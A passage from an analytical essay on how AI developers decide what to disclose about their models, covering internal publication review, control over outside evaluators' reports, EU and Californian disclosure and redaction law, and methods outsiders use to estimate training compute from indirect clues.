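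Kwon's message can be read as a request for solutions alongside bad news, or as a reason to hold the bad news back. The team's place in the company gives some support to the second reading. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that the team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reportedly answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane's job includes protecting the company's public position, so economists who reported to him indirectly had an obvious reason to be careful.

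Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, had complained about publication review under his own name a year earlier. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that people now reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policies and accepted that a company could reasonably have some limits, but for him they had "become too much". He also left because he wanted more independence and time for other research.

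In an earlier dispute, according to Fortune (2024), Sam Altman criticised Helen Toner for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner was then on OpenAI's board and responsible for overseeing Altman, but her publications could still cause conflict.

OpenAI has published its rules on training secrets in general terms. When it released its policy on raising concerns in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that confidentiality agreements still forbade current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cited the technology's implications for US national security. An OpenAI researcher who thinks the public should know a model's size therefore can't simply publish it.

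### Control over outside evaluators

Anthropic has a public general policy against publishing capabilities research, but it didn't explain in the policy who decides which papers are covered. More is known about the company's recent negotiations with outside evaluators, who test models and write their own reports.

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks seemed to have changed.

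Anthropic said the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. The company said that evaluators it had worked with before could choose their methods, their conclusions and what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it didn't seek to approve the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

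OpenAI's changes to reports can go beyond removing secrets. RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, says that OpenAI removed non-public data from a report on an incident in which AI agents disrupted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and also altered the report's structure, tone and emphasis. Researchers said that the main conclusions stayed the same, so the changes may not have hidden anything important. But tone and emphasis affect a company's reputation, and changing them isn't necessary to protect a trade secret.

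### What reviewers look for

The same few concerns recur across these companies, but the concerns vary in how strong the evidence for them is and in how well they explain why training details are omitted.

| Concern | Example | Evidence | Bearing on training details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use to competitors | DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers | Unnamed staff; Hassabis confirmed the commercial pressure | Strong, especially for methods and data mixtures |
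| Product timing | Meta's push for FAIR to do more product work | Unnamed staff | Possible, but the link to publication dates is unclear |
| Reputation | Google's request for a positive tone | Internal correspondence | Weak for a parameter count; stronger for embarrassing data |
| Legal exposure | Legal risks removed from Google's paper on training data | One person familiar with the matter | Strong for data sources, because of copyright |
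| Security | OpenAI's ban on revealing trade secrets | OpenAI's own statement | Strong for efficient methods; weak for a parameter count |

Reviewers can have several concerns about one paper. For example, a list of data sources might help a competitor, embarrass the company and attract a lawsuit. If a reviewer only calls the paper "strategic", even its authors may not know which concern led to the decision.

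### Who writes the system card?

Brundage writes that the teams he led drove the first several system cards OpenAI published and started the company's programme of testing by outside experts. Those first cards probably included GPT-4's. Policy researchers would naturally have focused on risks and safeguards, which may partly explain why the cards contain so much about testing and so little about training.

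But Brundage doesn't say who made the final decision about a card's contents. OpenAI stated its refusal to give GPT-4's training details in the main technical report, and he doesn't say who wrote that statement. When he left in October 2024, OpenAI broke up his last team, AGI Readiness, and moved its members to other teams. His account therefore can't show who decided what to omit from the card for GPT-6 Astra.

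Google's model cards probably go through a different process from its research papers. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card was late, but it still came out within weeks of the model, at a time when DeepMind was reportedly holding back strategic papers for six months. However, the card contained little about training that a reviewer might have wanted to delay.

It isn't clear whether lawyers, security staff or product managers can veto a figure in technical reports, or whether anyone has the job of arguing for disclosure. Companies may not make a new decision for each model. Anthropic, for example, used the phrase "proprietary mix" in 2024 and was still using it in 2026. If its staff start each report from the previous one, an omission could last for years without anyone reconsidering it.

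## What must developers disclose by law, and what may they redact?

In the European Union and California, developers no longer decide entirely for themselves what to publish. The EU's AI Act has required them to document their models since August 2025, and two California laws took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires developers to publish a model's parameter count or training compute, but the EU requires them to record both and give them to regulators on request.

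The table shows what each group can expect to receive. The California column combines AB 2013, a law on training data, with SB 53, a law on the most powerful models.

| Detail | Public, EU | Public, California | Businesses building on the model, EU | Regulators, EU, on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count and architecture | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Training compute | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required, with training time and energy use |
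| Data sources | Main public datasets, most important crawled domains, general descriptions of the rest | High-level summary, including sources or owners | Type and origin of the data | How the developer obtained and selected the data |
| Data mixture | Broad size bands only | Number of data points, in ranges | Not required | Number of data points and their main characteristics |
| Training method | Not required, apart from some data processing | Not required, apart from data cleaning | Not required | Description of the training process |

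### Documents for regulators and business customers

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists the architecture, the number of parameters and the training process among the documentation's contents. The copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists the number of floating-point operations, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption.

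This covers most of what OpenAI refused to describe in the GPT-4 report. But developers have to provide the documentation only on request, so the AI Office may not know the size of a widely used model unless it has asked.

Developers must also give information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The European Commission's *Annex 12* lists the architecture and number of parameters among the required information, but not the training compute. A start-up that builds a product on GPT-6 Astra therefore has a better legal claim to know the model's size than a scientist who studies it. But the Act makes this duty subject to the protection of trade secrets, and a developer could argue that its parameter count is a trade secret. It could also make customers sign a confidentiality agreement before they see the figure.

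Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The public loses little information about size, since anyone can count the parameters in the downloaded files. The exemption doesn't cover the public summary of training data.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, puts all this information in a single Model Documentation Form. The form marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. A developer can record a model's compute and release date on the same form but give the compute figure only to regulators. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing what they have documented, but doesn't oblige them to.

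A developer that rejects the form still has to provide the information the Act requires. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that xAI signed only the Code's chapter on security. Companies that signed the Code scored slightly higher in the 2025 transparency index, but Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to what happens after release, such as usage policies, rather than to training.

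### What the public summary requires

The public summary of training content is the EU's main disclosure to everyone else. Its stated purpose is to help people exercise their rights, especially copyright holders who want to know whether a developer used their work. In the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the Commission also mentions data protection, scientific research and competition. It tried to balance these interests against trade secrets by requiring different levels of detail for different kinds of data:

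- **Public datasets:** the developer must name every "large" one, meaning a dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets used for that type of data, such as text or images.
- **Licensed data:** it has to say whether it has signed commercial licences with rights holders, and for which types of data, but not with whom.
- **Other private datasets:** it must name the main ones that are already publicly known and describe the rest in general terms.
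- **Crawled websites:** it must name its crawlers, give the dates of collection and list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small companies can list 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
- **User data:** it must describe which of its products supplied the data.
- **Synthetic data:** it must name the general-purpose models that generated the data, if they are on the market.

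The Commission expressly doesn't require developers to disclose the "exact mix and composition" of their sources. It also wanted to protect exactly how developers curate their data and train their models. The competitive argument is strongest for these details, so leaving them out is reasonable. The Act limits the public summary to training content, so the template also omits model size and compute, for which the argument is weaker.

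Under the 3% rule, a developer can leave out even a dataset that it trains on several times. GPT-3's training data, for example, included 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl and 3 billion from Wikipedia. If those were its only public datasets, the threshold for naming a dataset would be about 12 billion tokens, and OpenAI wouldn't have had to name Wikipedia, even though it trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia more than three times over. In 2020, OpenAI voluntarily published more about GPT-3's data than the EU now requires.

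The size bands reveal even less, because the top band for text covers anything over 10 trillion tokens. Maynard's *Grok 4.5 AI Act training data* compares 11 entries and finds six in that band, including Grok 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters.

The Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain that isn't on the published list. This would often be more useful to a small publisher than a list of the largest sites, but it is voluntary.

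### How specific are the companies' answers?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty to publish a summary began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes both companies for putting only very brief descriptions of the data in their model cards, as they had for earlier models. By late January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only four summaries, all from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements.

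OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra was on time, dated 2 September 2026, the day before the company put the model on the EU market. But it listed types of website instead of domain names, which is probably its clearest shortfall. OpenAI could point out that the Commission's notice also describes the answer as being "in a summarised narrative form", but this defence is weak because the template requires a list and gives "example.com" as a sample entry.

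OpenAI's answer on public datasets is harder to judge. Naming only Common Crawl could be correct for text if no other public text dataset passed the 3% threshold. But OpenAI also ticked images, audio and video in that section and named no dataset for any of them. For images, that answer is complete only if OpenAI used at least 34 public datasets, each supplying 3% or less of the public image data, and the same applies to audio and video. OpenAI may have done this, but readers can't check it from the template.

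Some of the wording would fit almost any model. OpenAI described the private data it obtained from outside partners for Astra as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts", and its *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* contains the same passage with only the model's name changed. OpenAI also wrote that its disclosures apply to all later releases of Astra. That can hold only while the training data stays much the same. If further training makes the summary out of date, the European Commission's *General FAQ* requires updates every six months, or sooner after a materially significant change.

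Other companies' summaries have similar gaps. AI Accountability Lab found that most developers named Common Crawl but not the dated versions they used, so a publisher can't check whether its pages were included. It criticised Anthropic for writing that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft for describing filters it "may use". Google covered a whole family of models in one document, which makes it hard to tell which data went into which model. Anthropic listed no crawled domains, although Reddit had sued it over alleged scraping.

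The summaries are also hard to find. The lab found some of the companies' pages almost by accident, and OpenAI links to its summary from a help page about the AI Act.

A company could meet every legal requirement and still lose points in the lab's grading, so a low grade doesn't prove that it broke the law. Blankvoort and colleagues, who designed the method, split the template into 242 items, gave more weight to those they thought important, and counted optional questions as mandatory. They wanted to reward developers that disclosed more than the minimum.

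A high grade doesn't always mean that a developer was unusually open, either. The image-model developer Bria AI scored 95% for usefulness, but it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

### What the AI Office can do about a vague summary

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

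European Commission guidance says the AI Office will check whether the summary complies but not whether a developer used a particular book or photograph. AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says the AI Office is investigating compliance.

The developer of a model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. If the developer no longer has some of the information, or finding it would be disproportionately difficult, it must state what is missing and justify the gap. Developers don't have to state or justify the omission of a new model's size or compute, because the template doesn't require either figure.

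### California's training data law

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022 and offered to Californians, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data that covers at least 12 items. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, these include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
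- the number of data points, which the developer can give as a range;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data;
- when it collected the data and first used it; and
- whether it used synthetic data.

AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose how much of their data came from each source, the parameter count or the compute. Conventus Law points out that the statute has no trade-secret exemption, but also no penalties or enforcement procedure. It is unclear whether "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be specific enough to comply. If it is, developers have little need for an exemption, because they can keep secrets by describing their data vaguely.

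Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that the formatting of Anthropic's AB 2013 statement suggests its own chatbot wrote it, and that Anthropic and its competitors aren't taking the law seriously. The formatting is weak evidence of this, because Anthropic's staff could have used Claude to write the statement and then checked it carefully. It matters more whether readers can learn from the statement where the data came from.

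xAI, by contrast, went to court. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the company relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. In its request for an injunction, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI called AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap to its models.

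The word "roadmap" seems exaggerated for a high-level summary with figures in ranges. xAI has a better argument for withholding the sources or owners of its datasets, since naming them could reveal a supplier to competitors. Its selection of data could also be a trade secret, even if other people own each document. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own proprietary information. That is a fair objection to secrecy about where the data came from, but less so to secrecy about how xAI chose it.

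In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, partly because the state hadn't ruled out enforcing the law against it. But to support its Fifth Amendment claim that California was taking its property, xAI had to show that the information it would have to disclose was a trade secret. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the judge found the claim too abstract.

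To win in court, xAI would probably have to tell a judge what the secret is and why it is valuable. That is a serious obstacle for a company that wants to say as little as possible, though courts can keep such evidence confidential.

The lawyer Loring (2026) explains that the judge held only that xAI hadn't met the demanding standard for emergency relief, and didn't decide that AB 2013 is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In July, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief supporting the state and arguing that such laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule later in 2026.

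### Redactions under SB 53

SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. That is over 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a developer releasing such a model to publish a transparency report with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use.

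A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in a system card. The required disclosures don't include size, compute, data or training method.

Developers may redact information when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. In the published version, they must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

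Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon and summarizes the results in its system card, but removes a paragraph that names the most useful laboratory technique. SB 53 would require it to tell readers that it had removed technical details of a biological test and that publishing them would endanger the public. The law would not allow it to remove a low score because the result was embarrassing.

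OpenAI explained its GPT-4 omissions much more loosely, citing competition and safety without saying which reason applied to which omission. Under SB 53, a developer couldn't cite competition alone and would need to claim a trade secret. In California, that means roughly information that is valuable because others don't know it and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The redaction must also be necessary, so a company that could protect itself by rounding a number would have trouble justifying removing it entirely.

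The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the five-year retention rule makes it harder for a company to claim that the missing text no longer exists. But readers can't see that text, so they still have to rely on the company's description of it. For a large developer, a $1 million penalty is also small compared with the fines the AI Office can impose.

The redaction rule's main limitation is that it applies only to documents the developer publishes to comply with SB 53. A developer that leaves the parameter count out of its system card hasn't redacted anything the law required. If OpenAI released GPT-4 today, it could do what it did with Astra and omit the same details without even giving the explanation that critics attacked in 2023.

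### New York and federal law

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version let developers publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions", including for trade secrets and public safety, but gave state authorities access to a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53, so the redaction rules that apply from January 2027 are probably similar to California's.

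Regulators will also receive some information that the public doesn't. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice as sources of private reporting duties. It recommends that developers publish high-level summaries and give sensitive details, such as how much computing power they devote to internal models, to regulators or trusted outsiders. Some information could become public after a short delay. Delayed publication would suit training compute figures well, because their commercial value fades over time.

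California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the summaries don't have to include the models' size or compute. They are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't use that law to obtain them.

The state laws could be vulnerable to federal action. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override one and a court could strike it down. SB 53 already allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers report safety incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead, but they must still publish a transparency report.

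### Secrecy about compute and the reach of the law

SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but it doesn't require developers to publish how much they used. Outsiders may therefore be unable to prove that a company should have published a transparency report. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The legislature told it to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. They usually could if developers published a compute figure, even one rounded to one significant digit.

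## What can readers still infer from reports and system cards?

An outsider who wants to know whether a model passed California's threshold of 10^26 operations can start with the developer's own documents. Companies that withhold a compute figure often publish related details, such as the type of chip or a comparison with an earlier model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes of two open-weight models and the GPU time used to train the larger one. In the system card for GPT-4.5, a closed model, OpenAI (2025) gave neither figure but compared the model with GPT-4.

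### Kinds of indirect evidence

| Kind of clue | Example | What a reader can infer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative figure | gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer GPU-hours than gpt-oss-120b | The smaller model saw about a seventh as many tokens | Assumes the chips worked equally efficiently on both |
| Category of data source | GPT-4.5's data was public, came from partners or was made in-house | OpenAI made some of its own training data | No names or shares |
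| Knowledge cutoff | October 2023 for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 | OpenAI may have trained it long before the release | A developer can leave out recent text |
| Hardware | OpenAI trained gpt-oss on Nvidia H100 chips | The top speed of each chip | The real speed may be far lower |
| Contributor list | The GPT-4 report ends with statements of who did what | How OpenAI divided the work | Roles don't reveal methods |
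| Contamination check | OpenAI tested gpt-oss on "held-out" problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site | It probably trained on other Codeforces problems | No count of the problems used |
| Comparison with an earlier model | gpt-oss reuses GPT-4o's filters for dangerous material | OpenAI had filtered GPT-4o's data too | No description of the filters |

Relative figures are useful because some of the unknowns cancel out. For each token, gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion parameters and gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion. With a tenth of the GPU time, gpt-oss-20b would therefore train on about 14% as many tokens as gpt-oss-120b, however fast the chips were.

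Knowledge cutoffs are easy to overinterpret, since they show only that the developer was still collecting data at that date. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* gives GPT-4.5's cutoff as October 2023, 16 months before its release. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a commentary written at the launch, takes the early cutoff as a sign that OpenAI had finished training the model long before and was using it internally. That may be right, but the gap wasn't unusual for OpenAI. It was about 18 months for GPT-4 and 14 for gpt-oss.

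Contamination checks can show what a developer collected from the web. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI disclosed that the model had seen a minority of the exam questions during training. OpenAI ran each exam again without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. Readers can infer that the training data included old exam papers or discussions of them, but not how much of either.

Contributor lists help competitors find people to recruit, and readers can look up the contributors' earlier papers for hints about the method. As of June 2026, the web page introducing OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* lacked this clue, because it listed the author only as "OpenAI".

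The gpt-oss card is most revealing where it compares the gpt-oss models with OpenAI's closed ones, because the comparisons also disclose facts about the closed models. It confirms that GPT-4o and o4-mini share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and that gpt-oss uses an extended version of it. It also shows that OpenAI used similar reinforcement learning techniques to train gpt-oss and o3 to reason.

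System cards can also show that a figure readers want doesn't exist. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, so it has no single parameter count. OpenAI trains the router partly on people's behaviour, such as when they switch models. Afridi and colleagues point out that such designs make it hard to separate the model from the product around it. They chose not to reconstruct undisclosed architectures from unverified sources and treated the missing details as part of how companies govern their models.

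### The GPT-4 scaling graph

OpenAI made one of the GPT-4 report's main technical claims without disclosing any absolute amount of compute. It wanted to show that it could predict a large model's results from small ones, since a developer can't afford to repeat a very large training run to tune the settings. It trained smaller models with the same method, recorded each one's loss (its error in predicting the next word) and fitted a curve:

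L(C) = a × C^b + c

C is training compute, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as compute rises. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with no more than about 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, then extended it to predict GPT-4's final loss. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

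The compute axis sets GPT-4 to 1, so a model with a ten-thousandth of its compute appears at 0.0001. Changing the unit alters the constant a but not the shape of the curve or the quality of the fit. The graph would look the same if every model on it had used a hundred times more compute.

One absolute figure would be enough to calibrate the whole axis. Epoch AI, an outside group, estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On that estimate, a run with 10,000 times less compute used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and one with 1,000 times less used about 2 × 10^22, a sixteenth of GPT-3's total. If OpenAI had published the compute for even one small experiment on the graph, readers could have worked out GPT-4's, so OpenAI had to withhold the figures for its smallest runs as well.

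Competitors can't use the vertical axis to get around this, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, which they can't test their models on. For a second graph, OpenAI used HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, and models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But it sorted the problems into six groups by how well its own smaller models had done and plotted only one group. Its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

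### Working out the compute for gpt-oss

OpenAI gives the size of gpt-oss-120b as 116.8 billion parameters. It also disclosed that training took 2.1 million H100-hours, which the downloaded files don't show. A reader can convert the H100-hours to FLOP.

1. Multiply 2.1 million hours by 3,600 to get 7.56 × 10^9 seconds of chip time.
2. Multiply by the H100's top speed, about 10^15 operations a second with the 16-bit numbers often used in training. The result is 7.56 × 10^24.
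3. Multiply by the utilisation, the share of the top speed that the chips reach in practice. They lose time waiting for data and for one another. At 30% to 40%, the total is 2.3 to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is seven to ten times GPT-3's compute. At $2 an hour, the chips would have cost $4.2 million.

The result depends on the assumed speed, which readers can check against the number of tokens it implies. Dividing the total compute by 6 × 5.13 billion active parameters gives 74 to 98 trillion tokens. OpenAI disclosed only "trillions", and nearly 100 trillion would be surprisingly many for such a cheap model.

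Nvidia's *GPT OSS 120B*, part of its software documentation, gives another reason for doubt. It records a test in which 64 H100s trained a model of this design. Each chip averaged 58 trillion operations a second, about 6% of its top speed, and processed 1,966 tokens a second. Such low utilisation is plausible because each layer has 128 experts (separate blocks of parameters) but uses only four for each token, so the chips have to hold and move many parameters for relatively little arithmetic.

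| Assumption | Operations per second per chip | Total compute | Tokens implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in Nvidia's test | 5.8 × 10^13 | 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 14 trillion |
| 30% utilisation, 16-bit | 3 × 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 74 trillion |
| 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 4 × 10^14 | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 98 trillion |
| 40% utilisation, 8-bit | 8 × 10^14 | 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 196 trillion |

The bottom row assumes that OpenAI trained with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The total in the top row is probably too low, because Nvidia was running a brief test on a small cluster, while OpenAI used specially optimised code. Still, the highest total is almost 14 times the lowest, even though OpenAI published the chip type, the GPU time and the active parameters.

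It is also unclear what the 2.1 million hours cover. OpenAI gives the figure in its section on pretraining but calls it the time for "the training run". If it includes the later reinforcement learning, the model saw fewer tokens in pretraining than the table implies.

### Epoch AI's three estimation methods

Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models and has to estimate many of the figures in it. Its *Estimation* describes three ways to estimate training compute.

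One way to estimate training compute is the hardware method used above for gpt-oss. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 days of V100 chip time. From this, Epoch AI estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation.

Epoch AI prefers to count the operations from the architecture and the amount of data when it can, which avoids guessing the hardware utilisation. It estimates that the original Transformer of 2017 needed 3.1 × 10^8 operations to process a token, and three times that in training because of the backward pass. Google's researchers trained it for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, so the total was about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. For most language models, this method reduces to 6 × parameters × tokens.

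If neither method is possible, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off how much compute would usually produce the closed model's score. It then checks how much the estimate changes when it leaves some results out, and considers what it knows about the developer's computing resources. For leading models of 2024, it compared them only with models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

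Readers can't tell from test scores alone whether a developer used more compute or a better training method. If a developer found an undisclosed way to halve the compute it needed, an estimate based on test scores would be roughly twice the compute it had used. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects test scores, since that would be circular.

Epoch AI labels its estimates by how far off they might be, with a 90% confidence interval for each label:

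| Label | Likely error in either direction | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Up to 3 times | Everything reported, or only the utilisation missing |
| Likely | Up to 10 times | More details missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | Up to 31 times | Chips and training time both unreported |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, the interval around 2 × 10^25 FLOP runs from about 6 × 10^23, only twice GPT-3's compute, to 6 × 10^26, well above California's threshold. The same uncertainty carries over to the smallest runs on the GPT-4 graph. Readers can be sure that GPT-4 used at least 10,000 times as much compute as those runs, but the absolute amounts are much less certain.

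Even Epoch AI's "confident" label may overstate the certainty of estimates for some recent designs. Epoch AI applies it when only the utilisation is missing, because language model runs typically reach 30% to 50%. The speed in Nvidia's gpt-oss test corresponds to a utilisation of about 6%.

### Estimates for closed models

There is no known Epoch AI estimate for an individual closed model released in 2026. Epoch AI's most relevant recent work, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), announced estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and running models. A company's total capacity limits how large a training run can be, but doesn't show how much of that capacity the company used for one model.

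A newer model hasn't necessarily used more compute, either. Epoch AI inferred in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* that OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. GPT-5's final run could therefore be smaller than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 in total, including experiments.

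Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's data from February 2026, shows how missing disclosures distort the trends. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, mainly because leading companies stopped reporting theirs, while estimated training compute kept rising. Epoch AI's first estimate above 10^26 FLOP was for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

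OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs is a good test of the hardware method. If 100,000 chips with the speed of an H100 ran for 30 days at 30% utilisation, training compute would be about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chips were two and a half times as fast and ran for six months at 50% utilisation, it would be about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 25 times as much. Both scenarios are invented, but both are compatible with what OpenAI disclosed, and only the second exceeds California's threshold.

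Companies sometimes narrow the range by correcting outsiders. After the commentary on GPT-4.5 came out, Anthropic told Interconnects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wouldn't count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At a rental price of $2 an hour, $30 million would pay for 15 million H100-hours. At 35% utilisation, that is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits Anthropic's statement. The calculation assumes that the whole cost was for chips and that Anthropic paid roughly the rental price.

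### The GPT-4.5 card that changed within hours

On the day it released GPT-4.5, OpenAI wrote in the system card that the model "is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM", and that it improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than ten times. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that OpenAI deleted the "not a frontier model" line hours later, for unclear reasons. Interconnects also found the line missing from the updated card.

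Neither account mentions whether OpenAI also removed the efficiency claim. The web page introducing the card doesn't include the claim, but that page contains only the introduction, and the claim originally appeared much later in the document. There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI deleted the frontier line, but no confirmation that it deleted the efficiency claim.

The claim was hard to interpret anyway. OpenAI may have meant that it could reach a given level of performance with a tenth of the training compute. It can hardly have meant that GPT-4.5 was ten times cheaper to use, because it charged $75 for a million input tokens, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4. A tenfold gain in efficiency is also different from a tenfold increase in compute. If GPT-4.5 had both, its effective compute would have been about 100 times GPT-4's.

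Many readers nevertheless concluded that GPT-4.5 had used ten times GPT-4's compute. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* called this possible, because OpenAI had written about what each new "order of magnitude of compute" brings. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters. His statement is better evidence because he worked on the system, but it describes the team's goal rather than the compute it used.

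Readers can also use test scores to check estimates of training compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months to estimate how scores rise with compute. By that estimate, GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as expected for a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute. However, a smaller increase in compute combined with better methods could have produced the same scores.

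Estimates of the model's size varied too. Interconnects assumed that the tenfold increase came from five times the parameters and twice the data, and suggested five to seven trillion parameters. Kahn cited outside experts who thought the model could have as many as four or five trillion.

The disagreement over compute is much larger. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which implies 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, as Mertens and colleagues calculated, its total was about 4 × 10^27. A tenfold increase over Epoch AI's GPT-4 estimate would give 2 × 10^26, which is 20 times smaller. Any study that uses such figures for closed models should test whether its conclusions hold under both estimates.

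### What these clues can't recover

All three estimation methods produce a total, from which readers can infer very little about the data mixture. Training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes the same compute whether a tenth or half of them are code. OpenAI disclosed that gpt-oss's training text focused on science, coding and general knowledge, but readers can't use that to work out each subject's share or identify the sources.

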